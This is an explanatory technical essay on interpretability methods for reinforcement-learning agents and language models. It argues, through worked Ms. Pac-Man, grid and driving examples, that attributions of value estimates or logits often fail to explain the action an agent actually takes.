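# Explaining a value estimate versus explaining the decision actually taken

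## What a model computes and what it then does

Most methods for explaining an AI system identify which parts of the input or the network raised or lowered a number the system computed, such as an estimate or a score. A system that acts then uses a rule to turn its numbers into an action, such as a move, a word or a steering command, so explaining a number does not necessarily explain the action.

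One example is a program that has learned to play the maze game *Ms. Pac-Man*, in which the player eats dots while four ghosts give chase. A power pill turns the ghosts blue for a few seconds, during which the player can eat them for large bonuses. An eaten ghost goes back to the centre of the maze and is dangerous again when it returns. *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies* (2017) uses a learning scheme that awards 10 points for a dot and 1,600 for the second blue ghost eaten on one pill, and deducts 500 for a collision with a dangerous ghost.

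Suppose the program is at a junction. It can reach a blue ghost through either the left or the right corridor, but a reborn ghost is coming down the right one. The program rates the position at 1,500 points, which is high, and turns left. The rating is high because of the blue ghost. Since the program could reach that ghost either way, it turned left because of the reborn ghost. A heat map with a bright spot on the blue ghost would correctly explain the high rating but not the left turn.

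Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, make the same distinction between explaining behaviour (the choice of an action) and explaining predictions (estimates of how well things will go). They add a third category, outcomes, which are the rewards the agent actually collects through its behaviour. They argue that earlier work often left unclear which of the three it was explaining.

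### States, policies and values

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by acting and receiving rewards. The *state*, written s, is what the agent observes at one moment. For Ms. Pac-Man, *Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World* (2011) uses a state that includes the position and direction of each ghost, whether the ghost is blue and for how long, and the number of lives left. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in every state.

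The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, each usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 now, 0 at the next step and 50 at the step after that give a return of 10 + 0 + 0.81 × 50 = 50.5.

Since chance affects what happens next, agents estimate expected returns. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the link between them, which for a finite list of actions is

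V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s,a).

The state value is thus an average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Suppose Q(s, left) is 1,500 at the junction and Q(s, right) is 900. V(s) is then 1,500 for an agent that always takes the better action and 1,200 for one that chooses by tossing a fair coin.

The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the state value, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). For the agent that always takes the better action, left has an advantage of 0 and right an advantage of −600. Wang and colleagues wanted a network that estimates V and A separately, because in many states the choice of action hardly matters. In the driving game Enduro, for example, steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. But adding a constant to V and subtracting it from A leaves every Q unchanged, so the Q values alone don't determine V and A. Wang and colleagues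 therefore subtracted the unweighted average over actions from each advantage, which makes the two advantages at the junction +300 and −300. Researchers call both versions the advantage.

### Logits and probabilities

A language model chooses among *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it usually has no action values. For each token in its vocabulary, it computes a *logit*, a raw score that can be positive or negative and has no unit. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the last step in *The Token Not Taken*. The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers h, takes the dot product of h with a learned vector wᵢ for each token i, and adds a learned constant bᵢ to get the logit zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ. Many game-playing networks also produce logits, one for each action. The word *score* can cover any number, action value or logit, that a model computes for an option before choosing.

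The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the *temperature*. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens.

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
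| deny request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The logits are the same in all three columns, but the agent denies the request about once in thirteen draws at a temperature of 2 and less than once in a thousand at 0.5.

### From scores to an action

The simplest rule is *argmax*, which takes the option with the highest score. In language models it is called greedy decoding. If two options tie for the highest score, Hydari and Iqbal note that software typically takes the one that comes first in its list. A common variant in game agents, epsilon-greedy, follows argmax most of the time but takes a random action with a small probability, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.001 in one experiment.

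Sampling draws an option at random according to the softmax probabilities. The draw normally uses a pseudo-random number generator, so a developer can repeat it by controlling the generator and all other conditions. Many systems first shorten the list of options. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2 and T = 1, the toy agent looks up the order with probability 0.76, escalates with probability 0.24 and can no longer deny the request. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the agent keeps three.

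Other agents learn a policy directly and train a value estimate alongside it. The *actor* outputs the policy, and the *critic* outputs the value estimate. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. *Understanding RL Vision* examines an agent of this kind, in which one network takes a single 64 by 64 pixel image and outputs both a value estimate and a set of action probabilities. The game's only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting a coin, so the value amounts to a discounted probability of finishing the level. The agent samples its next action from the actor's probabilities and doesn't use the value estimate to choose it.

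A program can also use the network's outputs to guide a search. A Go program, for example, can try out moves and replies in a model of the game, using the policy to choose which lines to examine further and value estimates to judge the positions at the end of them. It then plays the move that scores best or the one it examined most often. The network's initial output for the current position is therefore only one of many inputs to the decision. Wang and colleagues mention a Go network that beat a professional player after its developers combined it with search.

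### Assigning credit for a number

An *attribution* divides the credit for one output number among the inputs or among parts of the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore treats the model as a function that returns a single number, which for a classifier is the logit of one chosen class. Whoever runs the method has to choose that number. For the junction, it could be V(s), Q(s, left), the logit for left or the probability of left, and the same method can run on any of them.

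Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the version for text, in which one token is deleted, masked or replaced. In the maze, one would paint out a ghost and run the network again. Painting out the blue ghost should lower V(s) substantially. If the agent always takes the better corridor, painting out the reborn ghost should leave V(s) near 1,500 and raise Q(s, right). The results depend on what replaces the removed part. A black patch is itself something an image can contain, and an edited input may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the network's response to it is little evidence of how the network normally operates.

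Gradient methods use calculus instead of editing. The gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the example of the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). A *saliency map* is a picture of the gradients over all the pixels of an image. Wang and colleagues drew separate saliency maps for the value and advantage parts of their network on Enduro. The value output was sensitive to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage output was largely insensitive to the image while the road ahead was empty, and became sensitive when a car was immediately in front. They showed two frames, which is enough to illustrate the difference but not to measure how regularly it occurs.

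A gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal, because the output has levelled off and a tiny change in the feature no longer affects it. Integrated Gradients, a widely used remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies by how far each feature moved. Sarpong and Commey apply it to f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets an attribution of ½. With (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are valid because they compare the input with different references.

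Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the number being explained when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Beechey and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that passes two junctions. The first sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles; the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. To hide a feature, they average over the states the car visits that match the visible features. With nothing visible, the probability of a right turn is 0.5, because the car turns right at one junction and left at the other. At the first junction, seeing either the arrow or the distance raises it to 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25 over the two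 orders. Hiding one feature at a time would have given both of them zero. If one assumes instead that the car picks at random whenever it cannot see the arrow, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

They then run the calculation on the estimated value. Each action gives a reward of −1 and arrival gives 10, so the value is 8 at the first junction, 9 at the second and 8.5 with nothing visible. At the first junction, either feature alone lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8, so each gets a credit of −0.25. The arrow's credit for the right turn at that junction is +0.25. In their tic-tac-toe example, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so the estimated value is always zero and no square gets any credit for it, even when the agent must block the bottom-centre square or lose.

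### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what caused the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would rely on the model when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

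*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* offers a test that needs no human judge. It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. If a method's maps barely change, they can hardly be showing what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a gradient method that suppresses some of the signals passed back through the network, produced maps that looked much the same after the weights were randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one of them determines the label. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but a map's good looks are still not evidence that it shows what the network learned.

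Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will always be faithful, because explanations simplify. They call for assessing how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and inputs, which is still hard to measure. One common pair of tests checks whether the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, and whether its prediction stays the same when only those words are kept. Sun considers such tests proxies and validating faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly.

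*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In the paper's similar test of a language model with random weights, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could still predict, with some accuracy, whether a film review was positive. One error the paper distinguishes is a mismatch between measurement and claim, where the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. Using an attribution for V(s) to explain a left turn risks this error, even if the attribution explains V(s) perfectly.

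## What the mathematics says about scores and choices

An agent that follows argmax compares its scores with one another, so only the differences between them affect its choice. If two actions score 3 and 1, the agent takes the first, and it still takes the first if both scores rise by 100. For any number c that is the same for every action,

Q(s,a) + c > Q(s,b) + c exactly when Q(s,a) > Q(s,b).

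Softmax sampling has the same property, called *shift invariance*. Adding c to every logit multiplies every term exp(zᵢ / T) by exp(c / T), and this factor cancels when the function divides by the sum. The probabilities therefore stay the same at any temperature, and so do the shortlists in top-k and top-p sampling.

Adding the same amount c to every action's score does not change which action the agent takes, even if c depends on the input. A feature can therefore account for most of an action's score and still have no effect on the agent's choice.

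### A ghost and a pellet

Suppose the *Ms. Pac-Man* program reaches another junction, and its action values are simple sums. Left and right both start at 4. A high game score adds 6 to both. A ghost in the right corridor subtracts 0.5 from the value of right, and a pellet there adds 0.3.

| | Q(left) | Q(right) | Q(left) − Q(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| High game score | +6 | +6 | 0 |
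| Ghost | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Pellet | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.8 | +0.2 |

The program turns left. Because the effects add up, three methods give the same credits: removing features one at a time, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. These credits are the entries in the table. An attribution of Q(left), the score of the action taken, gives all the credit to the game score and none to the ghost. But without the ghost, right would score 10.3 and the program would turn right. If the high game score were removed instead, left would total 4.0 and right 3.8, so the program would still turn left.

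The state value doesn't explain the decision any better. For an agent that always takes the better action, V(s) is the larger of the two scores, 10.0. The ghost lowers V(s) only when the pellet is there, from 10.3 to 10.0, because without the pellet the program loses nothing by going left. Averaged over the two orders, the ghost's Shapley value is −0.15 and the pellet's is +0.15. The ghost's negative value is correct, because the ghost makes the program give up a pellet, but it doesn't show that the ghost is the reason the program turned left.

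Attributing the difference Q(left) − Q(right) assigns 0 to the game score, +0.5 to the ghost and −0.3 to the pellet. These credits add up to 0.2, the amount by which Q(left) exceeds Q(right). Subtracting the ghost's 0.5 leaves −0.3, which matches the program's behavior, since it would move right if the ghost were absent.

Explaining the difference between two scores doesn't require a new attribution method. One can compute gradients or Shapley values for each score and subtract them, provided both computations use the same reference input or the same way of hiding features. This works for gradients because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. For Shapley values, let v(C) be the number being explained when only the features in the set C are visible. The credit of feature i is a weighted average of the changes v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C). If v = u − w, each change in v is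 the change in u minus the change in w, and the weights are the same for both, so the credits also subtract. Beechey and colleagues list this property, linearity, among the axioms that uniquely determine Shapley values.

Subtraction fails for methods that discard signs, such as the many saliency maps that show only the size of each gradient. The ghost would get 0 for left and 0.5 for right, and subtracting would give −0.5, wrongly suggesting that the ghost counted against turning left.

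In image classifiers, attributions for different answers can look nearly identical. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes a class's score back through the network layer by layer, to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same, and each highlighted both animals. A contrastive version of the method highlighted only the zebra for "zebra".

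Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to agents by computing Shapley values for Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a), where a* is the action with the highest value and a is an alternative. They restrict the method to fully trained agents that always take a*. A partly trained agent may have unreliable action values. It may also not take a*, and the difference would then explain a choice the agent didn't make.

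The advantage also removes whatever is common to all actions, but the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is V(s) and the agent always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero in every state, and so is its gradient. If the baseline is instead the unweighted average of the action values, left has an advantage of 0.1, to which the ghost contributes +0.25 and the pellet −0.15.

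### Offsets in trained networks

An action value is a forecast of the return, so training determines its overall level. A network that added 100 to every action value would make bad forecasts. The 6 points from the game score may accurately predict how the game will go, and an attribution that includes them explains the forecast well.

By contrast, training does not fix the absolute level of a classifier's logits. Developers usually train classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, apply this to saliency maps. If any function g(x) of the input is added to every logit,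 the predictions and the loss stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. They conclude that an individual logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes such an alteration of an image classifier. The alteration adds the same quantity, computed from the activations of a late layer, to every logit. This changes attributions based on logits but leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

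A network can be altered this way on purpose, but that doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading offsets. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue that it could. Two training runs could end in networks that give the same probabilities around some input, while the logit gradients rank one feature far above another in the first network and far below it in the second. They show this algebraically but don't measure how often it happens.

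Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to know why maps of logit gradients often look sensible in practice. They suggest that a logit also acts as a measure of how typical the input is of its class. The gradient of the zebra logit would then show which changes make a picture look more like a zebra. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, so that this implicit measure matched the real images more closely, and the gradient maps became more informative. Making the match worse made the maps less informative. If they are right, a logit map can be informative and still not explain why the network answered "zebra" rather than "horse", since stripes, legs and a mane all make a picture more typical of a zebra, but only the stripes distinguish it from a horse. They recommend that researchers who test a map by deleting pixels measure the change in probability or accuracy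 rather than in the logit.

### Three or more actions

With two actions, there is only one difference to explain. Suppose the junction also has an upper corridor. Its value starts at 4, the game score adds the same 6, a piece of fruit adds 1.5, and a second ghost subtracts 2, for a total of 9.5. The program still turns left, and right is still the runner-up.

The attribution of Q(left) − Q(right) is unchanged, so the second ghost still gets zero. But if the second ghost disappeared, up would score 11.5 and the program would choose up. Comparing the chosen action only with the runner-up can therefore miss a decisive feature, just as looking only at Q(left) did.

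Linearity does not help attribute the winning margin, which is Q(left) minus the larger of Q(right) and Q(up), because the larger of two scores isn't a fixed combination of them. The best alternative to left is right when the second ghost is present and up when it is gone. A complete account needs a separate difference between Q(left) and the score of each alternative. That is easy with three corridors but harder for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

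Shi and colleagues offer a summary that subtracts the mean score of all actions from the score of the best one. This is the advantage with an unweighted baseline. At the three-way junction, it gives the first ghost a credit of 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.17 and the second ghost 2 / 3 ≈ 0.67, so both ghosts get some credit. However, the mean also includes actions that had no chance of being chosen. Suppose a fourth corridor is a dead end that scores −50, and a third ghost in it lowers this to −70. Removing that ghost could not change the choice, but its credit would be 20 / 4 = 5, which is 40 times the first ghost's credit of 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 with four corridors.

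### Gradients of a choice

Gradient methods need an output that changes smoothly, and the result of argmax does not. At the two-way junction, let g be the amount the ghost takes from right, so that left leads by g − 0.3. The program turns left when g is above 0.3 and right when it is below. Changing g from 0.50 to 0.49 doesn't affect the turn, so the gradient is zero. The same holds everywhere except at exactly 0.3, where the choice jumps and has no gradient. Mathematicians say the gradient is zero *almost everywhere*, because exact ties normally make up a negligible share of all possible inputs. Methods that remove whole features can still work on the choice itself, because they make changes large enough to cross the jump.

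For a system that samples, the probability of the chosen option changes smoothly and can take the place of the choice. Its logarithm is easier to work with:

log pₐ = zₐ / T − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

To get the gradient with respect to a feature x, differentiate the two terms. The first gives (1/T) ∂zₐ/∂x. The derivative of the logarithm of a sum is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum, so the second gives

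Σⱼ [exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)] · (1/T) ∂zⱼ/∂x = (1/T) Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x.

The result is

∂ log pₐ/∂x = (1/T) [∂zₐ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x].

Because the probabilities sum to one, this is the same as

∂ log pₐ/∂x = (1/T) Σⱼ pⱼ (∂zₐ/∂x − ∂zⱼ/∂x).

The last line is a probability-weighted average of the differences between the chosen option and each option. The chosen option's difference from itself is zero, so only the other options contribute. If x raises all logits equally, every difference is zero, and so is the gradient.

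If the program uses its two action values as logits and samples at a temperature of 1, it turns left with probability 0.55 and right with probability 0.45. If each feature has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, the gradient of log p(left) with respect to feature strength is 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22 for the ghost, −0.135 for the pellet and 0 for the game score. As the temperature falls, sampling approaches argmax. The ghost's gradient is about 0.60 at a temperature of 0.1, but only about one ten-millionth at 0.01, where the program is almost certain to turn left.

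The weights also give little influence to hopeless rivals, whose probabilities are close to zero. They don't fully solve the problem of the second ghost. At a temperature of 1, the gradient at the three-way junction is 0.17 for the first ghost and 0.50 for the second. At 0.1, it is about 0.59 for the first and 0.12 for the second. At either temperature, removing either ghost would make another corridor the best one. The gradient measures the effect of slightly weakening a ghost, and at low temperatures only a rival that is already close in value can benefit from that.

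*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) looks at a method for image classifiers that starts from the softmax probability for this reason. The method was better than the ordinary logit version at finding features that raise the probability of the target class. The reviewers found this rather obvious, since the method starts from that probability. They saw the method's value in the proof that its result is a weighted contrast with the other classes.

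Lerma and Lucas generally recommend gradients of the probability over gradients of a single logit. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from gradients at a late layer of the network. When the model is nearly certain, the gradient of the probability is close to zero, so the heat map shows little. They also tried the logarithm of the probability and mostly saw no noticeable difference. This is understandable because, for a single input, the two gradients differ only by the factor pₐ, which is the same for every feature. Taking the difference between two logits cancels any offset common to both, and the gradient does not fade as the model becomes certain. The drawback is that someone has to choose which rival's logit to subtract.

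### The action gap

The *action gap* is the score of the best option minus the score of the second best. At the junction it is 0.2, while the scores are about 10. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, defined it for two actions as |Q*(s,1) − Q*(s,2)|, where Q* is the action values under the best possible policy. He wanted to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. Once the error in each estimate is less than half the gap, the agent picks the right action, and more accurate estimates don't change its choice. In his example of an agent moving along a chain of 500 states, after k rounds of calculation the error in the values had shrunk roughly in proportion to 0.95ᵏ, and the loss from wrong choices roughly in proportion to 0.95 to the power 1.85k. At those rates, 50 rounds cut the error to about 8% of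 its initial size and the loss to under 1%. An attribution of a score can therefore reflect estimation errors that have no effect on what the agent does.

When the gap is small, small errors can matter. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent with an endless supply of cake. Eating a piece brings a reward of 1 and a 50% chance of ending up in a bad state permanently. Abstaining brings no reward but is better in the long run by a small amount, ε. An estimate that is off by ε can lead the agent to eat cake at every opportunity, which is the worst policy available.

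Small gaps between action values are common in tasks with many short steps. In one experiment by Bellemare and colleagues, an agent balances a simulated bicycle and rides it to a goal a kilometre away, acting every hundredth of a second. A successful ride typically takes 50,000 steps or more, so each step contributes little to it. They changed the learning rule to lower the values of inferior actions while keeping the best action best. With a discount factor of 0.9, this change widens the gap in the cake example from ε to about 1.8ε. Agents trained with the old and new rules can therefore make the same choices from different action values, and attributions of those values can differ too.

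*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that an agent is more likely to confuse two actions when their values are close, but then loses little reward by taking the wrong one. A person may still want to know why a car turned left, even if turning right would have been almost as good.

Explanation methods often replace a network with a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates its scores. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the two must choose the same action. If their scores differ by at most e for every action, and the surrogate scores its best action more than 2e above every other, the network chooses that action too.

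The proof is short. Let a be the surrogate's choice and b any other action. The network's score for a is at least R(a) − e, and its score for b is at most R(b) + e. Therefore

S(a) − S(b) ≥ R(a) − R(b) − 2e > 0,

so a beats b in the network as well. The factor of 2 is there because the surrogate may overrate one action and underrate the other. The argument also works with the roles of the two models exchanged. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses that form when it states that a change of a given size in the scores can alter the greedy action only where the action gap is at most twice that size.

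With a margin of 0.2, the condition requires an error below 0.1, or about 1% of the score. A surrogate that gives left 9.89 and right 9.91 is off by only 0.11 on each score, but it picks the wrong direction. A surrogate that captured the effect of the game score perfectly but left out ghosts and pellets would be within 0.2 of both scores here. It could be accurate over thousands of positions and still give no basis for choosing a direction. A good fit to the scores is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate explains the choices.

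The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A surrogate that gives left 13.0 and right 12.8 has errors of 3 and fails the condition, although it makes the same choice. Measuring the error in the differences between action values avoids this problem. If the surrogate's top action leads each rival by more than the surrogate's error in estimating that lead, the choice is the same.

Yan and colleagues measured how often their condition holds. Their surrogate scores each action by a weighted sum of the returns it earned in training cases. They tested it on three tasks with three actions each, with real inputs and returns they constructed themselves. The condition held for 95.5% of inputs in an electricity market bidding task, 91.9% in a loan approval task and 79.9% in a credit limit task.

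They also found that two models can agree on choices for different reasons. In the bidding task, they compared the network with a separate rule that scores each bid by how well it did in the 50 most similar past cases. The two picked the same bid for 95.9% of inputs, but for the most aggressive of the three bids, the correlation between their scores was only 0.112. Reproducing the network's choice is therefore necessary for a surrogate to explain it, but not sufficient.

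### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) ask what would happen if the agent could not see a feature. Their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), started with a criticism of earlier studies that had applied Shapley values directly to an agent's value function. Hiding a feature in such a calculation changes the forecast, but the forecast is still for an agent that sees every feature. An agent that could not see the hidden feature might act differently.

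Their example is a small grid with four ordinary squares in two rows, where going north is always best. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so going north is worth 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. The agent observes its coordinates x and y. For a square in the bottom row, the expected value with both coordinates hidden is the average over the four squares, 8.5. Revealing y lowers it by 0.5, to 8. Revealing x first leaves it at 8.5, because each column has one square in each row, and revealing y then lowers it by 0.5 again. The Shapley value of y is therefore −0.5, even though the agent goes north and collects a return of 8 whether or not it knows y.

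The 2025 version of SVERL calculates separate credits for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Hiding a feature means something different for each:

- *Behaviour*: hiding a feature changes the probability that the agent takes the action.
- *Outcomes*: the agent acts without the hidden feature in the state being explained and with full information everywhere else, which can change the return it gets.
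- *Predictions*: hiding a feature changes the estimate of the return but not the agent's actions.

In the grid, y gets −0.5 for predictions but zero for behaviour and outcomes. In the tic-tac-toe example, every square gets zero for predictions. The opponent's two squares get the most credit for outcomes, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block the line and lose.

We can also apply the behaviour target to the ghost and the pellet. Suppose that hiding a feature removes its effect on the scores and that the program tosses a coin when they tie. With nothing visible, it turns left with probability 0.5. It always turns left when only the ghost or both are visible, and always turns right when only the pellet is visible. The ghost's Shapley value for the left turn is +0.75, the pellet's is −0.25 and the game score's is zero. The signs match those for Q(left) − Q(right), but the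 proportions differ because the choice depends only on which score is higher, not on how much higher it is.

Shi and colleagues object that SVERL analyses contributions to the expected return and so cannot explain why an agent prefers one action to another. This is true of SVERL's explanations of outcomes and predictions, but less fair to its explanation of behaviour, which in effect compares the actions when there are only two. With more actions, the probability of the chosen action contrasts it with all the others together, and comparing it with one particular alternative needs a separate calculation. *ReShap* (2026) likewise applies Shapley values to the policy's output.

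A feature can also change behaviour without changing the outcome. In the 2023 paper, an agent reaches a junction where the left and right routes to its destination are equally short. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign gets substantial credit for the left turn but none for the agent's performance.

In the later paper's small version of Mastermind, the same clue gets positive or negative credit depending on what is being explained. The agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code is AB or BA. It then guesses BA. The clue gets positive credit in explanations of the guess and the outcome, because it narrows down the possible codes. It gets negative credit in the explanation of the prediction, because a clue of zero would have left only BB. In the paper's Minesweeper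 example, the square that revealed the second mine's location got the most credit in explanations of behaviour and outcomes. The explanation of the prediction mostly separated opened squares, which had positive credit, from unopened ones, which had negative credit.

The Minesweeper board has 16 squares and about 175,000 possible states, which is near the limit for exact calculation. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets of visible features, or 65,536 for this board, and each requires an average over states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate both the averages and the final credits. Explanations for larger problems then depend on how accurate these networks are.

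### What the agent would do without a feature

Each SVERL explanation depends on an assumption about how an agent would act if it could not see part of its input. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of the self-driving car. Agent A follows the arrow on the sign and turns at random if the arrow is hidden. Agent B can use either the arrow or the distance and turns at random only if both are hidden. The two agents always make the same turns when the whole sign is visible.

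At the first junction both directions lead to the goal, and the return is 8 either way. At the second junction, the correct turn gives a return of 9 and the wrong one takes the car off the map and gives −1, so a random turn gives 4 on average.

| Junction and target | Agent A: arrow | Agent A: distance | Agent B: arrow | Agent B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, probability of turning right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
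| First, outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, outcome | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

No one could distinguish the two agents from records of the cars' ordinary driving, but the distance gets half the credit in one and none in the other, because the explanation depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise.

SVERL's standard method is to average over the matching states, which researchers call *conditional* hiding. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies restricted to the visible features, this average is closest to the original policy in mean squared error. For the car, conditional hiding gives agent B's results even if the car's program never reads the distance. This happens because 10 miles always goes with a right arrow in the states the car visits, so one can infer the arrow from the distance.

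The alternative is *marginal* hiding, which fills in the hidden features with values from other states, whether or not they fit the visible ones. For a program that reads only the arrow, this gives agent A's results. Its defenders argue that a feature the program doesn't use should always get zero credit, which marginal hiding guarantees. But it creates impossible inputs, such as a sign that combines the right arrow of the first junction with the 2 miles of the second. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional hiding because a policy's response to a state that cannot exist is hard to interpret. They add that most neural networks use every available feature to some degree, so exact zeros would be rare anyway. They accept that the choice may depend on the user.

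The choice between conditional and marginal hiding also matters in the example of the ghost and the pellet. If high game scores tend to occur late in the game, when there are more ghosts, then a high score is evidence of a ghost in the right corridor. The game score adds the same amount to both actions, so marginal hiding would give it no credit for the left turn, but conditional hiding would give it some.

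## Perturbation experiments on game-playing agents

Atari video games are the usual test for saliency maps of trained agents. The agent's only input is the screen, so a researcher can blur or cover part of it, run the network again and see which outputs change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) did this separately for the actor and the critic in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Later studies often compare their methods with this one.

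### Separate maps for the actor and the critic

Each of their agents has a single network that outputs one logit per action and one value estimate. The method blurs a small round patch of the current frame and measures how much the outputs change, then repeats this for patches five pixels apart. If zₐ is the logit of action a for the original frame and z′ₐ its logit for the blurred one, the patch's importance to the actor is

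S(actor) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

and its importance to the critic is

S(critic) = ½ (V − V′)².

The two maps usually highlighted very different regions. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The actor's map of a fully trained agent highlighted the ball and the paddle, while the critic's map highlighted the upper left corner, where a tunnel through the bricks would bring many points. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien before the agent shot at it, while the critic's map was still bright around an alien the agent had just destroyed. The critic's map moved to the new target when the agent was about to be rewarded for hitting it. These are qualitative observations from videos of a few games.

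The actor formula adds up the squared changes in all the logits, so it also counts changes that are the same for every action. Suppose the *Ms. Pac-Man* program at the two-way junction used its scores as logits. Removing the high game score lowers both logits by 6, which gives ½ (36 + 36) = 36. Removing the ghost changes one logit by 0.5, which gives 0.125. The game score has no effect on the turn, but the formula makes it 288 times as important as the ghost. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change before squaring would correct this, giving the game score zero and the ghost 0.0625.

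Greydanus and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities because the maps looked sharper. Training does not fix the overall level of the logits, so some of the bright areas could come from shifts common to all the logits. The maps alone are not enough to determine how much.

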